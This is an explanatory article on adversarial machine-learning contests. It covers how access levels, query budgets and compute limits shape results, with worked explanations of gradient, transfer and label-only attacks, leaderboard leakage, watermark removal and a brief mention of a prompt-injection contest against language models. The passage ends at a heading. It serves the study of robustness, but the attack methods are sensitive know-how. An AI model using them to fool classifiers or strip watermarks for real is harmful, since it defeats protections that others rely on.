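# Query budgets, model access levels and compute limits as rules of adversarial contests

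## What do the rules of an adversarial contest fix about the attacker?

In an adversarial contest, some participants try to make a machine-learning model fail. In many of these contests, other participants build the models and try to make them hard to fool. Researchers turned to this format because testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks doesn't show how it would hold up against attacks nobody has written yet. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) gave that reason in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* for the contest they ran at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS.

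Most contests call for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a photograph that a standard image classifier correctly labels as a tiger cat. After a slight, well-chosen change to the pixel values, the same classifier labels it as a bus.

Suppose the photograph measures 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier receives it as 12,288 numbers between 0 and 255, one for each of three colours at each pixel. An attacker who moves each number up or down by 4 alters the whole picture, yet a person would hardly notice. The size of this perturbation depends on the measure. The largest change to any one number is 4, while the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between the old and new lists of numbers, is 4 × √12,288, or about 443. The 2017 contest capped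 the largest change at 4, 8, 12 or 16, depending on the batch of images, and counted how many images the classifier got wrong. The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018 ranked attacks by the L2 distance they needed, smallest first.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows, can see and can do. An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts, or targeted, where the model must give one particular wrong label. What the attacker knows and sees depends largely on how the organisers run the contest. In a 2017 contest, teams submitted programs. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and every defence on every altered image, and gave an attack one point each time a defence mislabelled an image. The attack programs never received a defence's output. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, also had teams submit programs but connected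 each attack to a live model, so that it could try an image, read the label and adjust. Other organisers let entrants keep their programs and upload only the finished images. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, did this for the first two stages of a contest for the computer-vision conference CVPR.

### What the attacker can see

White-box access gives the attacker the model's architecture and weights. With these the attacker can compute gradients: for each of the 12,288 numbers, how fast the model's error grows as that number changes. The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

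x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, J the model's error and ε the allowed change. The step moves every number in the image by ε in whichever direction raises the error. It requires one forward pass to compute the model's output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Many small steps work much better than one large one.

Without the weights, an attacker has to rely on what the model returns. If it returns scores, say 0.80 for "tiger cat" and 0.05 for "bus", the attacker can estimate the gradient by experiment: raise one number slightly, send the image again, and note that the cat score has slipped to 0.799. Done one number at a time, a single gradient for a 64-by-64 image costs more than 12,000 queries. Later methods change many numbers at once. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, report that attackers with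 full scores can find many untargeted adversarial examples in under 100 queries each. (The letters stand for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research.)

Many deployed systems return only a final answer. The attacker cannot see that a change has lowered the cat score from 0.80 to 0.60, because the answer is still "tiger cat". In a decision-based attack, the attacker instead starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, moves it step by step towards the original photograph, and keeps only the steps after which the answer is still wrong.

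An attacker may also know a defence's algorithm but not its parameters, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) call partial awareness in *SoK*. For example, someone who has read that a contest entry removes noise from images before classifying them can train a denoiser of the same design and practise attacks on it. This copy is a surrogate model, one that the attacker owns and uses as a stand-in for the target.

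Surrogates matter most where the rules allow no queries. In these transfer attacks, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a surrogate, with white-box access to it, and hopes that they also fool the target. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that carry over anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Fooling several surrogates at once improves the odds, and the team that won both attack tracks in 2017 used eight of them for its untargeted attack. *Wild Patterns* (2017) objects to the phrase "zero knowledge" because even attackers without queries nearly always have some idea of the training data. In the 2017 contest, everybody knew that the targets sorted photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a public image collection for which anyone can download trained models.

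These levels can be ranked only partly. Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank one kind of information above another when a fast procedure can compute the weaker from the stronger. The weights yield the scores, and the scores yield the label, which is the class with the highest score. Knowledge of the model's design falls outside this ranking, because nobody can compute a model's answers from its design alone, and an attacker may have both. Some services keep their weights secret but return gradients as an "explanation" of each answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use such explanations, therefore separates what the attacker knows about a model from what the interface discloses.

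More information does not guarantee a stronger attack in practice. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries each, and their best attack using the top score mostly did worse than an existing one that used only the label. An attacker who has scores can always ignore them, so the result points to a gap in the known methods. In a contest, the access level therefore limits how strong an attack can be, and how close entrants come to that limit depends on their skill.

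The same access levels apply to language models with little change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the weights and gradients, those who receive the model's scores for possible next words, and those who receive only the generated text.

### Queries, submissions and computation

A query is one input that the target model receives and answers. Suya and colleagues count only queries made before the attacker sends the final adversarial input. Contests need the same distinction because every contest eventually runs the target on the finished attack. A query budget caps the count. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), which describes privacy attacks as formal games, builds the cap into the interface. A counter starts at zero and rises by one with each query. The interface returns a label while the counter is at most N, and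 nothing after that.

A submission is an entry a team gives the organisers for scoring. Local computation is work a team does on its own machines without contacting the target, such as training surrogates and attacking them. Organisers who run the attack code can also limit how much computation it uses.

| Contest | Queries while building an attack | Submissions | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | None | Three optional trial rounds, then the final | 500 seconds per 100 images |
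| Adversarial Vision Challenge 2018 | Up to 1,000 per image | One per track every 24 hours | 900 seconds per 10 images |
| CVPR 2021, first two stages | None | 3,007 over the whole contest | On the entrants' own machines |

The time limits in the table apply only to the submitted program, not to the team's earlier work. A team may spend weeks training a network to produce adversarial examples and then submit the trained network, which alters each image in a moment.

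Submissions and queries are less distinct than the table suggests. CVPR entrants could not reach the target models, but the organisers ran every upload on those models and scored it. Suppose a team uploads 5,000 images, only one of them altered, and the score is the share of wrong answers. The score will be either zero or 1 in 5,000, which tells the team whether the altered image fools the hidden model, so the upload works as a label-only query. A better-designed upload can reveal more, because the number of wrong answers can take 5,001 values and so carries up to log₂ 5,001, or about 12, bits of information, compared with one bit for a right-or-wrong answer. A limit of L submissions a day over T days is therefore a budget of L × T scores, even if the rules grant no queries.

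Contestants in ordinary prediction contests have exploited scores in this way. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes an entry that reached fourth place out of 848 in the first stage of a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts such contests. The entrant inferred the test labels from successive scores without ever downloading the data.

It is harder to tell whether anything similar happened at CVPR. The organisers replaced the target models for the second stage, which lasted seven days. Among the top five teams, the two with the highest success rates in the first stage fell from 95% and 93% to 80% and 77%, while the eventual winner fell only from 87% to 83%. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), the winning team's account, describes a method that can work without feedback from the target. The team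 split its surrogates into two groups, built each image on one group, and used the other to decide when the change was large enough. Some teams may well have tuned their attacks to the first set of targets, but the drop is weak evidence of this because the organisers also chose harder models for the second stage, and two of the five teams improved.

Organisers often set submission caps for reasons unrelated to the attacker. The contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) allowed each team ten attacks a day because people had to check the images by eye. The contest in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), where entrants tried to trick language models, allowed 500 submissions a day of ten prompts each, or 5,000 scored prompts. Scores also accumulate over the years. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of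 ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

*The Ladder* (2015) proposes a leaderboard that leaks information more slowly by giving a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) observes that any leaderboard leaks some information, because a score that revealed nothing would be useless to entrants. The more thorough remedy is to judge the final on examples not used for any earlier score, as all three contests in the table did.

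### Describing an attacker with (Q, D, P)

A label such as "black-box" leaves out most of what the rules fix about the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes an attacker by three items, written (Q, D, P). Q is the query budget, the total number of calls to the model. D is the data budget, the number of distinct inputs available to the attacker. P is the interface profile, which covers what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the answer before returning it, and what the attacker receives.

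Libon and colleagues devised the notation for distillation, in which someone trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Their test case was a defence that slightly distorts the answers to spoil them as training material. Its designers had tested it on 5,231 prompts with one query for each, and it had looked effective. Libon and colleagues doubled the number of queries on the same prompts and deleted repetitive passages from the answers. At the three mildest of five settings, the cheap model regained almost all the accuracy it had lost to the defence. They conclude that the reported loss of accuracy is a property of the threat model used to measure it, not of the defence.

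In a contest, D is best read as the number of original images or tasks the attacker has to work on, because almost every altered image sent to a target is distinct. Libon and colleagues do not count local computation, because a provider cannot control it. Contest organisers who run the attack code can control it, so their rules need a separate compute limit.

Imagine two contests over the same 200 images and the same hidden classifier. In contest A, the organisers run submitted code, which gets 60 seconds and up to 500 queries per image. That makes Q = 100,000 and D = 200. Under P, the code may send any image and receives only the classifier's label, unaltered. In contest B, entrants work at home with unlimited computation. Once a day for 50 days, they upload 200 altered images, and each evening they receive only the number that fooled the classifier. Contest B's rules grant no access to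 the classifier, but Q is still 10,000 because the classifier processes 200 images on each of 50 days. D is again 200, and P includes a step that adds up the 200 answers before entrants receive a result.

The two values of Q differ by a factor of ten, but the difference in profiles matters more. Code in contest A can collect 100,000 separate right-or-wrong answers. Entrants in contest B receive 50 counts with 201 possible values each, which carry at most about 380 bits in total. That is far too little information to estimate how the classifier behaves around each image, but enough to find out which of several surrogates transfers best. A team could therefore win one contest and do badly in the other, even against an identical model.

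A contest result is a measurement taken under stated limits. In 2017 the winning defence labelled 95% of the adversarial images correctly, averaged over all attacks, but only 12% of those from the attack that hurt it most. The defence that did best against its most damaging attack, labelling 54% of the images correctly, finished 24th. All of those attacks ran without queries, so neither the average nor the worst-case ranking covers an attacker who can send a thousand. The relevance of any contest result to models in use depends on how closely the contest's attacker resembles the people who attack them.

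## How much does seeing inside the model change the result?

The cleanest way to measure the effect of access would be to have the same attackers target the same model twice, once with its weights and once without, changing nothing else. Contests seldom come close to this because organisers who change the access usually also change the models, the data or the number of attempts. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who re-examined a contest's models after it ended.

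### Attacking unseen models at NIPS 2017

Attackers in the NIPS 2017 contest could neither see the defences nor query them. The contest had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Kurakin and colleagues averaged each attack's score over all defences and each defence's score over all attacks. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks.

| Track | Entries in the final | What the score counts | Winner | Organisers' best baseline |
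|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 91 | Images given any wrong label | 78.2% | 34.6% |
| Targeted attack | 65 | Images given the chosen wrong label | 40.2% | 20.0% |
| Defence | 107 | Images labelled correctly | 95.3% | 77.3% |

Success rates differed widely between individual pairs of attack and defence. TSAIL's untargeted attack fooled one of the defences on only 13.6% of images. The runner-up had almost the same average success rate, 77.7%, but fooled every defence on at least 34.1% of images. Every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defence.

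An attacker who has only surrogates faces a dilemma. A single large step along the surrogate's gradient is crude, while many small steps tend to exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. TSAIL's answer was to give the attack momentum:

g₍ₜ₊₁₎ = μ · g₍ₜ₎ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = x₍ₜ₎ + α · sign(g₍ₜ₊₁₎)

Here ∇J is the gradient at the current image, and dividing it by the sum of its absolute values gives every step equal weight. The running total g also includes the directions from earlier steps, at full weight because the team set μ = 1, so a direction that helps at only one step has little effect on the total. The untargeted attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the allowed change.

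The method didn't transfer at all for targeted attacks. TSAIL instead attacked a few public classifiers that it had the weights for and expected defenders to have built on. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) point out in *CAAD 2018* that the winning targeted score depended on this. Any attacker can download the same public network that a defender starts from, so part of this no-access contest was in effect white-box.

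TSAIL's defence was a denoiser, a network that subtracts suspected adversarial noise from an image before the image reaches a classifier. The team trained it to keep the classifier's internal outputs close to those for the clean image, because small amounts of noise left in the pixels can grow as they pass through the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, reported that it made the classifier more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. However, their white-box attacks used knowledge of the classifier but not of the denoiser.

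Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, removed that restriction. They used the released code and weights to run a standard multi-step gradient attack through the denoiser and the classifier together. When each pixel value could change by up to 4, the smallest limit in the contest, accuracy fell to 0%. The attack could also make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label every time.

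The second-placed defence, which scored 92.4%, randomly resized and padded each image, classified 30 such variants and averaged the answers. Its designers' strongest attack had reduced the method's accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced it to 0% with changes of about 8 per pixel value.

The advantage of white-box access looks much smaller when these results are compared with the most damaging transfer attack, which had already cut the two defences to 12% and 25%. This is a fairer comparison than the contest averages of 95% and 92%, which include many weak attacks. The later tests also used somewhat different models. TSAIL's contest entry combined four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and the runner-up had used a more robust base network than the one that Athalye and colleagues attacked.

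Attackers without access also caught up. CAAD 2018, a follow-up contest, still banned queries but let each pixel value change by up to 32, twice the 2017 limit. By then the code of the 2017 entries was public. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, tried several attacks on the top two defences from 2017. TSAIL's momentum attack, shortened to fit a tighter time limit, fooled each defence on about 70% of images. Sharma's team also reused the approach of the fourth-placed team from 2017, an attack network trained in advance on surrogate models for that year's limit, and doubled the changes it made. This fooled both defences on nearly all images.

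The two attacks had the same access and the same allowance, so the 30-point gap reflects the quality of the attack. However, the surrogates included two of the four networks in TSAIL's defence and the only network in the runner-up's, so the CAAD attackers knew a good deal about what was inside the finished defences even though they had no gradients from them.

### Two attempts to open the model

Brendel and colleagues argued from the NIPS 2017 results that defending against unspecific transfer attacks is much simpler than defending against attacks built for a particular model. Three of them already ran the Robust Vision Benchmark, which began in August 2017 and continuously tested submitted models against many attacks, including submitted ones. The attacks could request confidence scores and gradients. Brendel and colleagues considered this setting interesting for studying robustness but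 not a realistic security scenario.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, by contrast, calls a fully white-box contest the realistic one. It proposed a task that anyone can do, deciding whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, and allowed models to abstain. Defenders had to publish their code, training code and trained model. Attackers could then submit any picture, provided that a panel of people agreed unanimously on what it showed. A defence would fail if its model made a single confident mistake.

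To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required a correct answer on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. A new defence also had to withstand every successful picture from earlier weeks. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived 90 days as an official target, and the rest to the attackers who broke defences.

The full contest appears never to have started. Brown and Olsson (2018) announced in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that it would begin once defenders had beaten a fixed set of warm-up attacks. In January 2019 one entry came close, scoring 95% on the hardest attack. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all of them. According to the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page, the organisers are checking that entry and preparing the launch,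 but the project's code was last changed in September 2020.

Two of the warm-up attacks were black-box methods, and the other simply tried many rotations and shifts of each picture. All the defenders' results therefore come from fixed attacks, none of which anyone had adapted to a published defence. They reveal nothing about the white-box access that was to be the contest's main feature. (A white-box contest did take place in 2021, under a limit on computation.)

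### The bank-transaction tournament

In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) ran a tournament that used both kinds of access. The target was a neural network that used 300 of a client's bank transactions to estimate their risk of defaulting on a loan. Attackers could alter up to ten transactions per client, but had to keep each amount within the usual range for that kind of purchase because banks often have systems that detect and ignore fake transactions.

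The organisers measured damage by ROC AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen client who defaulted a higher risk than one who didn't. A perfect model scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a model that tends to rank clients backwards scores below 0.5. ROC AUC suits this task better than accuracy because only 4% of the clients defaulted, so a model that predicts no defaults would be 96% accurate.

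If four of 100 clients defaulted, there would be 4 × 96 = 384 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. The model would order about 265 of these pairs correctly with an ROC AUC of 0.69, but only 96 with an AUC of 0.25.

In the white-box phase, 58 participants had the network's code and weights and submitted 649 attacks. The organisers' simple example attack had lowered the network's ROC AUC only from 0.70 on untouched data to about 0.69. The best entrants cut it to about 0.25. Zaytsev and colleagues estimate from how the top score changed over time that a leaked model might last only about two weeks.

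In the black-box phase, the ten best attackers faced the ten best defenders. Each entered two solutions, and the organisers tried every attack on every defence, in two rounds. The attackers, who had never seen these defences, lowered ROC AUC by about 0.05 on average, and some attacks had almost no effect. Zaytsev and colleagues concluded that a truly effective attack needs white-box access, and that concealing the model is the most effective defence.

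But the two phases differed in much more than access. In the white-box phase, everyone attacked one unprotected network. In the black-box phase, they attacked models that skilled defenders had hardened for weeks. Many of these defenders had switched to boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees and work quite differently from a neural network. The attackers had to submit one set of altered transactions that worked against up to 20 defences. They also lost most of their feedback. In the white-box phase they could submit an attack, see its score on half of the test data and improve it, but in the black-box phase they had only two rounds. Any of these changes could have weakened the attacks.

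Zaytsev and colleagues also ran a comparison that removes most of these differences by holding the target fixed and varying only the model that guides the attack. At each step the attack generates 1,000 possible changes and keeps those that do the most damage according to the guiding model. The table gives the target's ROC AUC after attacks guided by its own scores and by those of the other model. The attacks changed ten transactions in the loan-default rows and only three in the rows on clients leaving a bank, which come from another dataset.

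| Target and task | No attack | Guided by the target's own scores | Guided by the other model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, loan default | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Boosted trees, loan default | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Neural network, client leaves bank | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees, client leaves bank | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Access to the target clearly matters, and this is much better evidence for it than the gap between the two phases. But the attack in the table needs only the target's scores, so an outsider who could get scores from the bank's model could run it with 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 queries per client, without seeing the model's weights. If the bank returned only a yes or no, or noticed thousands of enquiries about one person, the attack would fail because of the interface or the query budget.

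Gradients helped the attacker a little. A gradient-guided attack brought the same neural network down to 0.33, while the score-based attack brought it down to 0.40. The best attack in the tournament was a random search that used scores but no gradients.

A good surrogate can also replace access to the target. One of the defences averaged the boosted-tree model with another tree model trained on the same information. An attack guided by the boosted-tree model alone cut this defence's score from 0.74 to 0.43. The attacker in effect had half of the target, much like the 2017 contestants who attacked public networks that defenders had reused. When the surrogate and the target were different types of model, the attack did little more damage than random changes. White-box access is therefore best understood as having a perfect surrogate, and its value depends on how good the attacker's next-best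 surrogate is.

That also casts some doubt on the winning defence, which filtered out suspicious transactions before estimating the risk. Its ROC AUC never fell below 0.71 in the comparison, but none of the attacks used the filtered model's own scores. The attacks on TSAIL's denoiser in 2017 had the same limitation. Athalye and Carlini later attacked the whole system at once.

### Knowing which watermark to remove

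Contestants at NeurIPS 2024 attacked invisible watermarks, faint signals hidden in an image so that software can recognise where it came from. They received 300 watermarked images per track and had to remove the watermarks while preserving image quality. In the "beige-box" track, the organisers disclosed which watermarking methods they had used but not the settings; in the black-box track, they disclosed neither. Ding, An and colleagues report 298 teams and 2,722 submissions in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images.

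A team from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) won both tracks, and the SHARIF team finished in the top three of both. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) gives the final scores, where lower is better. The total is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two scores.

| Team | Track | Watermarks still detected | Loss of image quality | Total |
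|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | Black-box | 4.3% | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| MBZUAI | Beige-box | 3.7% | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| SHARIF | Black-box | 6.3% | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| SHARIF | Beige-box | 12.7% | 0.222 | 0.256 |

The winners left about 13 of 300 watermarks detectable when they didn't know the watermarking method and about 11 when they did. The small improvement came with lower image quality and a worse total score. SHARIF did much worse on both measures in the track that gave it more information.

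The extra information cannot have hurt the teams, since they could ignore it. The beige-box images may have been harder to clean, or the teams may have put less work into them. The tracks used separate sets of images, so the scores don't isolate the value of knowing the watermarking method. They do show that hiding the method gave little protection. The winners sorted the black-box images into four groups by the traces the watermarks had left and treated each group differently.

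The black-box attackers also had more help than the name suggests, because teams could check their results on the leaderboard five times a day in each track. According to Erasing the Invisible (2024), the contest's website, submissions ran from 16 September to 7 November, which allows up to 53 × 5 = 265 scores per track. An attacker outside the contest would get such feedback only if the watermark's owner let the public use the detector. The organisers had human judges choose the winners, in case a team's bad pictures scored well on the automatic quality measures.

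### The case for white-box rules

Cryptographers have long argued that security shouldn't depend on keeping a system's design secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, a rule now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Designs leak, and people who use a secret design can't tell whether it is strong or whether its weaknesses haven't been found because too few people have examined it.

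Athalye and colleagues apply similar reasoning to machine learning. They accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they think a convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training method and the ability to send queries. Athalye and Carlini add that a serious attacker will always consider that a defence may be in place. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

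Model weights would make a poor secret key. An attacker can often fool the target with examples made on a surrogate that is only nearly right, whereas a nearly right key doesn't work at all. Stolen weights are also harder to replace than a stolen key, because the defender has to train a new model, and many of the old adversarial examples may still work on it.

The bank tournament is the best counterexample, since hiding the models did seem to protect them there. But it had only ten attackers, who got two rounds and mostly used the wrong surrogate models. The defences from NIPS 2017 had looked just as safe at first, but no longer did after other people had a year to work on them.

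White-box rules also give a tighter measurement. Define a model's robust accuracy as the share of images it labels correctly under every change that the rules allow. Nobody can try every change, so a contest measures accuracy under the attacks that entrants actually submitted. That number can only be equal to or higher than the true one, which makes it an upper bound:

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack

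A stronger attack brings the bound closer to the true value. An attacker with the weights can run any query-based attack on a private copy as often as needed, and can also use gradients, so in principle the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one.

An attacker can also combine attacks by choosing the most effective one for each image. Suppose a model labels three images correctly, one attack fools it on only the first, and another fools it on only the second. Accuracy is 67% against either attack alone but 33% against the combination, because the model still labels only the third image correctly. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring defences image by image in this way. The worst-case scores from NIPS 2017 used the single most damaging attack across all images, so even the winning defence's 12% may have been too high.

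Some organisers reject these arguments. One malware-evasion contest began with white-box access and later changed to black-box. Brendel and colleagues had a similar objection to their own benchmark, that few outsiders receive the gradients of a working system. An upper bound on what an attacker with full access can do also holds for a weaker attacker, but it may be far too pessimistic to help a defender who only has to stop the weaker attacker.

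### When gradients mislead

Some defences cause gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues say these defences break the attacker's search procedure but leave the boundaries between the model's labels roughly where they were.

A classifier might first round every pixel value to the nearest ten. Values of 103 and 103.01 both become 100, so a tiny change has no effect. The gradient is then zero for almost every image, and the fast gradient sign method has no direction in which to move. But raising the value from 103 to 107 changes the rounded value from 100 to 110. An attacker who uses a surrogate model without the rounding step could still follow that model's gradient and find changes that fool both models.

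Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the filled and empty parts of a thermometer. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model to label adversarial examples correctly. Their own white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made using a different model, without any access to the target, left it with 67%.

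An attacker with less access had done more damage, so the white-box attack must have been weak. Athalye and colleagues replaced it with one that computes the output with the unchanged model but substitutes a smooth function for the encoding when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for the same kind of training without the encoding. The encoding had therefore weakened the model, although it had seemed to help.

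Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, another machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed security against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly. One of the six was the random resizing method from NIPS 2017. Each random choice gives a slightly different gradient, so following only one misleads the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke the method by averaging the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step. Its designers had thought an attack on the full range of choices computationally impossible.

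They list several other warning signs. A one-step attack shouldn't beat an attack with many steps, and random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. If the rules allow changes of any size, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole image.

One result from the bank tournament may be another case of gradient masking. The organisers' example defence removed a random tenth of a client's transactions, repeated this nine times and averaged the answers. A gradient attack on that same model lowered its ROC AUC only from 0.71 to 0.70. The defence could also be truly robust. An attack guided by the defence's own scores would help to show which explanation is right, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

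If organisers had used the designers' gradient attack to rank defences, thermometer encoding would have beaten plain adversarial training by 80% to 50%, even though plain adversarial training was the stronger defence. Any white-box contest or benchmark that uses a fixed set of attacks risks the same kind of error. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, combines white-box and black-box attacks to reduce this risk. It also excludes some kinds of defence on which standard attacks are unreliable, such as classifiers with zero gradients or random behaviour.

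A contest with human attackers can allow such defences if the attackers have time to study each one and write an attack for it. The 90 days in the bird-or-bicycle proposal would have given them that time.

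## What can an attacker learn from queries that return only a label?

Masking a network's gradients doesn't interfere with an attack that never uses them. Brendel and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first network's scores and leaves it with gradients close to zero. The fast gradient sign method failed against the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, still succeeded. The changes it had to make to the images were about 8% larger than on the undefended network for handwritten digits, and about 50% larger for small colour photographs.

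An attacker who doesn't use gradients needs many queries. Each right-or-wrong answer gives at most one bit, so 1,000 queries yield at most 1,000 bits. A 64-by-64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and listing whether each should go up or down would take 12,288 bits. The attacker therefore has to choose queries well and make assumptions about what the answers don't reveal.

The useful queries lie close to the decision boundary, the surface between images that fool the model and images that don't. Farther away, a small change to an image almost never changes the label, so the attacker learns almost nothing. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) says label-only attacks are hard to optimise because the search is confined to this narrow region.

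### Walking along the boundary

The starting image doesn't have to resemble the original. Random noise usually works for an untargeted attack, and any picture of the target class works for a targeted one. The attacker can then blend this image with the original and find the boundary by binary search. If a half-and-half blend still fools the model, the boundary lies in the half nearer the original; otherwise, it lies in the other half. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length.

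This crossing point is rarely the one closest to the original, so the attack has to move sideways. The Boundary Attack does this by trial and error. Let o be the original image and x the current adversarial one. The attack draws a random step η that meets two conditions:

‖η‖₂ = δ · ‖x − o‖₂

‖x − o‖₂ − ‖x + η − o‖₂ = γ · ‖x − o‖₂

The setting δ fixes the length of the step, and γ fixes how much closer to the original the step must end. In practice, the attack adds random noise, rescales the result to keep its distance from the original the same, and then moves slightly towards the original. It keeps the new image if the model still misclassifies it and otherwise tries again from the old one.

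The attack adjusts both δ and γ as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all small sideways steps should still fool the model. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack reduces δ. It reduces γ when too few complete steps succeed, and it has converged when γ approaches zero.

Brendel and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes that attacks needed on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. On average over 20 images, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes. The white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool, a faster white-box method, used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The Boundary Attack's final changes to the images were typically 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner.

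The attack used most of its 1.2 million queries on refinements that nobody could see. The table shows its progress on one image, with the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the usual 0–255 scale.

| Queries so far | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 |
| 1,053 | 23 |
| 3,470 | 3.3 |
| 42,213 | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 0.3 |

A cap of 1,000 queries would have stopped this attack while the picture was still visibly noisy, but a cap of 5,000 would have let it reach a change that few people would notice.

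### Estimating the direction of the boundary

The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails, although a failure also carries information, because it shows which directions lead back to the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put both kinds of answer to use. Each round of their attack starts with a binary search that brings the current image x almost onto the boundary. The attack then sends B copies of x, each shifted by a small distance δ in a random direction u_b, and records φ = +1 if the copy fools the model and φ = −1 if it doesn't. From these probes it computes

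v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Directions that lead to a wrong answer count as they are, and the others count in reverse. Their sideways parts tend to cancel out, so v points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the correct label. The next image is

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = α · o + (1 − α) · (x₍ₜ₎ + ξ · v / ‖v‖₂)

In round t, the attack moves the image outwards by ξ, starting with ξ = ‖x₍ₜ₎ − o‖₂ / √t and halving it until the image fools the model. It then uses a binary search to choose α, which sets how far the image moves back towards the original to reach the boundary again, usually at a closer point.

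Because the binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, the probes may return one answer more often than the other. Suppose 70 of 100 probes fool the model only because x lies slightly past the boundary. With successes scored as 1 and failures as −1, the average is 0.4. The attack subtracts this average from each score, so each success counts 0.6, each failure counts −1.4, and the two groups have equal total weight.

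Chen and colleagues use 100 · √t probes in round t. For a 64-by-64 colour image, their settings also imply about 21 queries per binary search, so a budget of 1,000 queries allows roughly five rounds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the version of the attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value kept about 70% of its adversarial images within 8/255 of the originals after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

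On the same images, targeted HopSkipJump matched white-box attacks after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. The comparison on ImageNet is less convincing. Untargeted HopSkipJump matched white-box attacks there after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but those white-box attacks were targeted, which is a harder task. Targeted HopSkipJump did not match them within 25,000 queries.

### Why a small budget rewards prior knowledge

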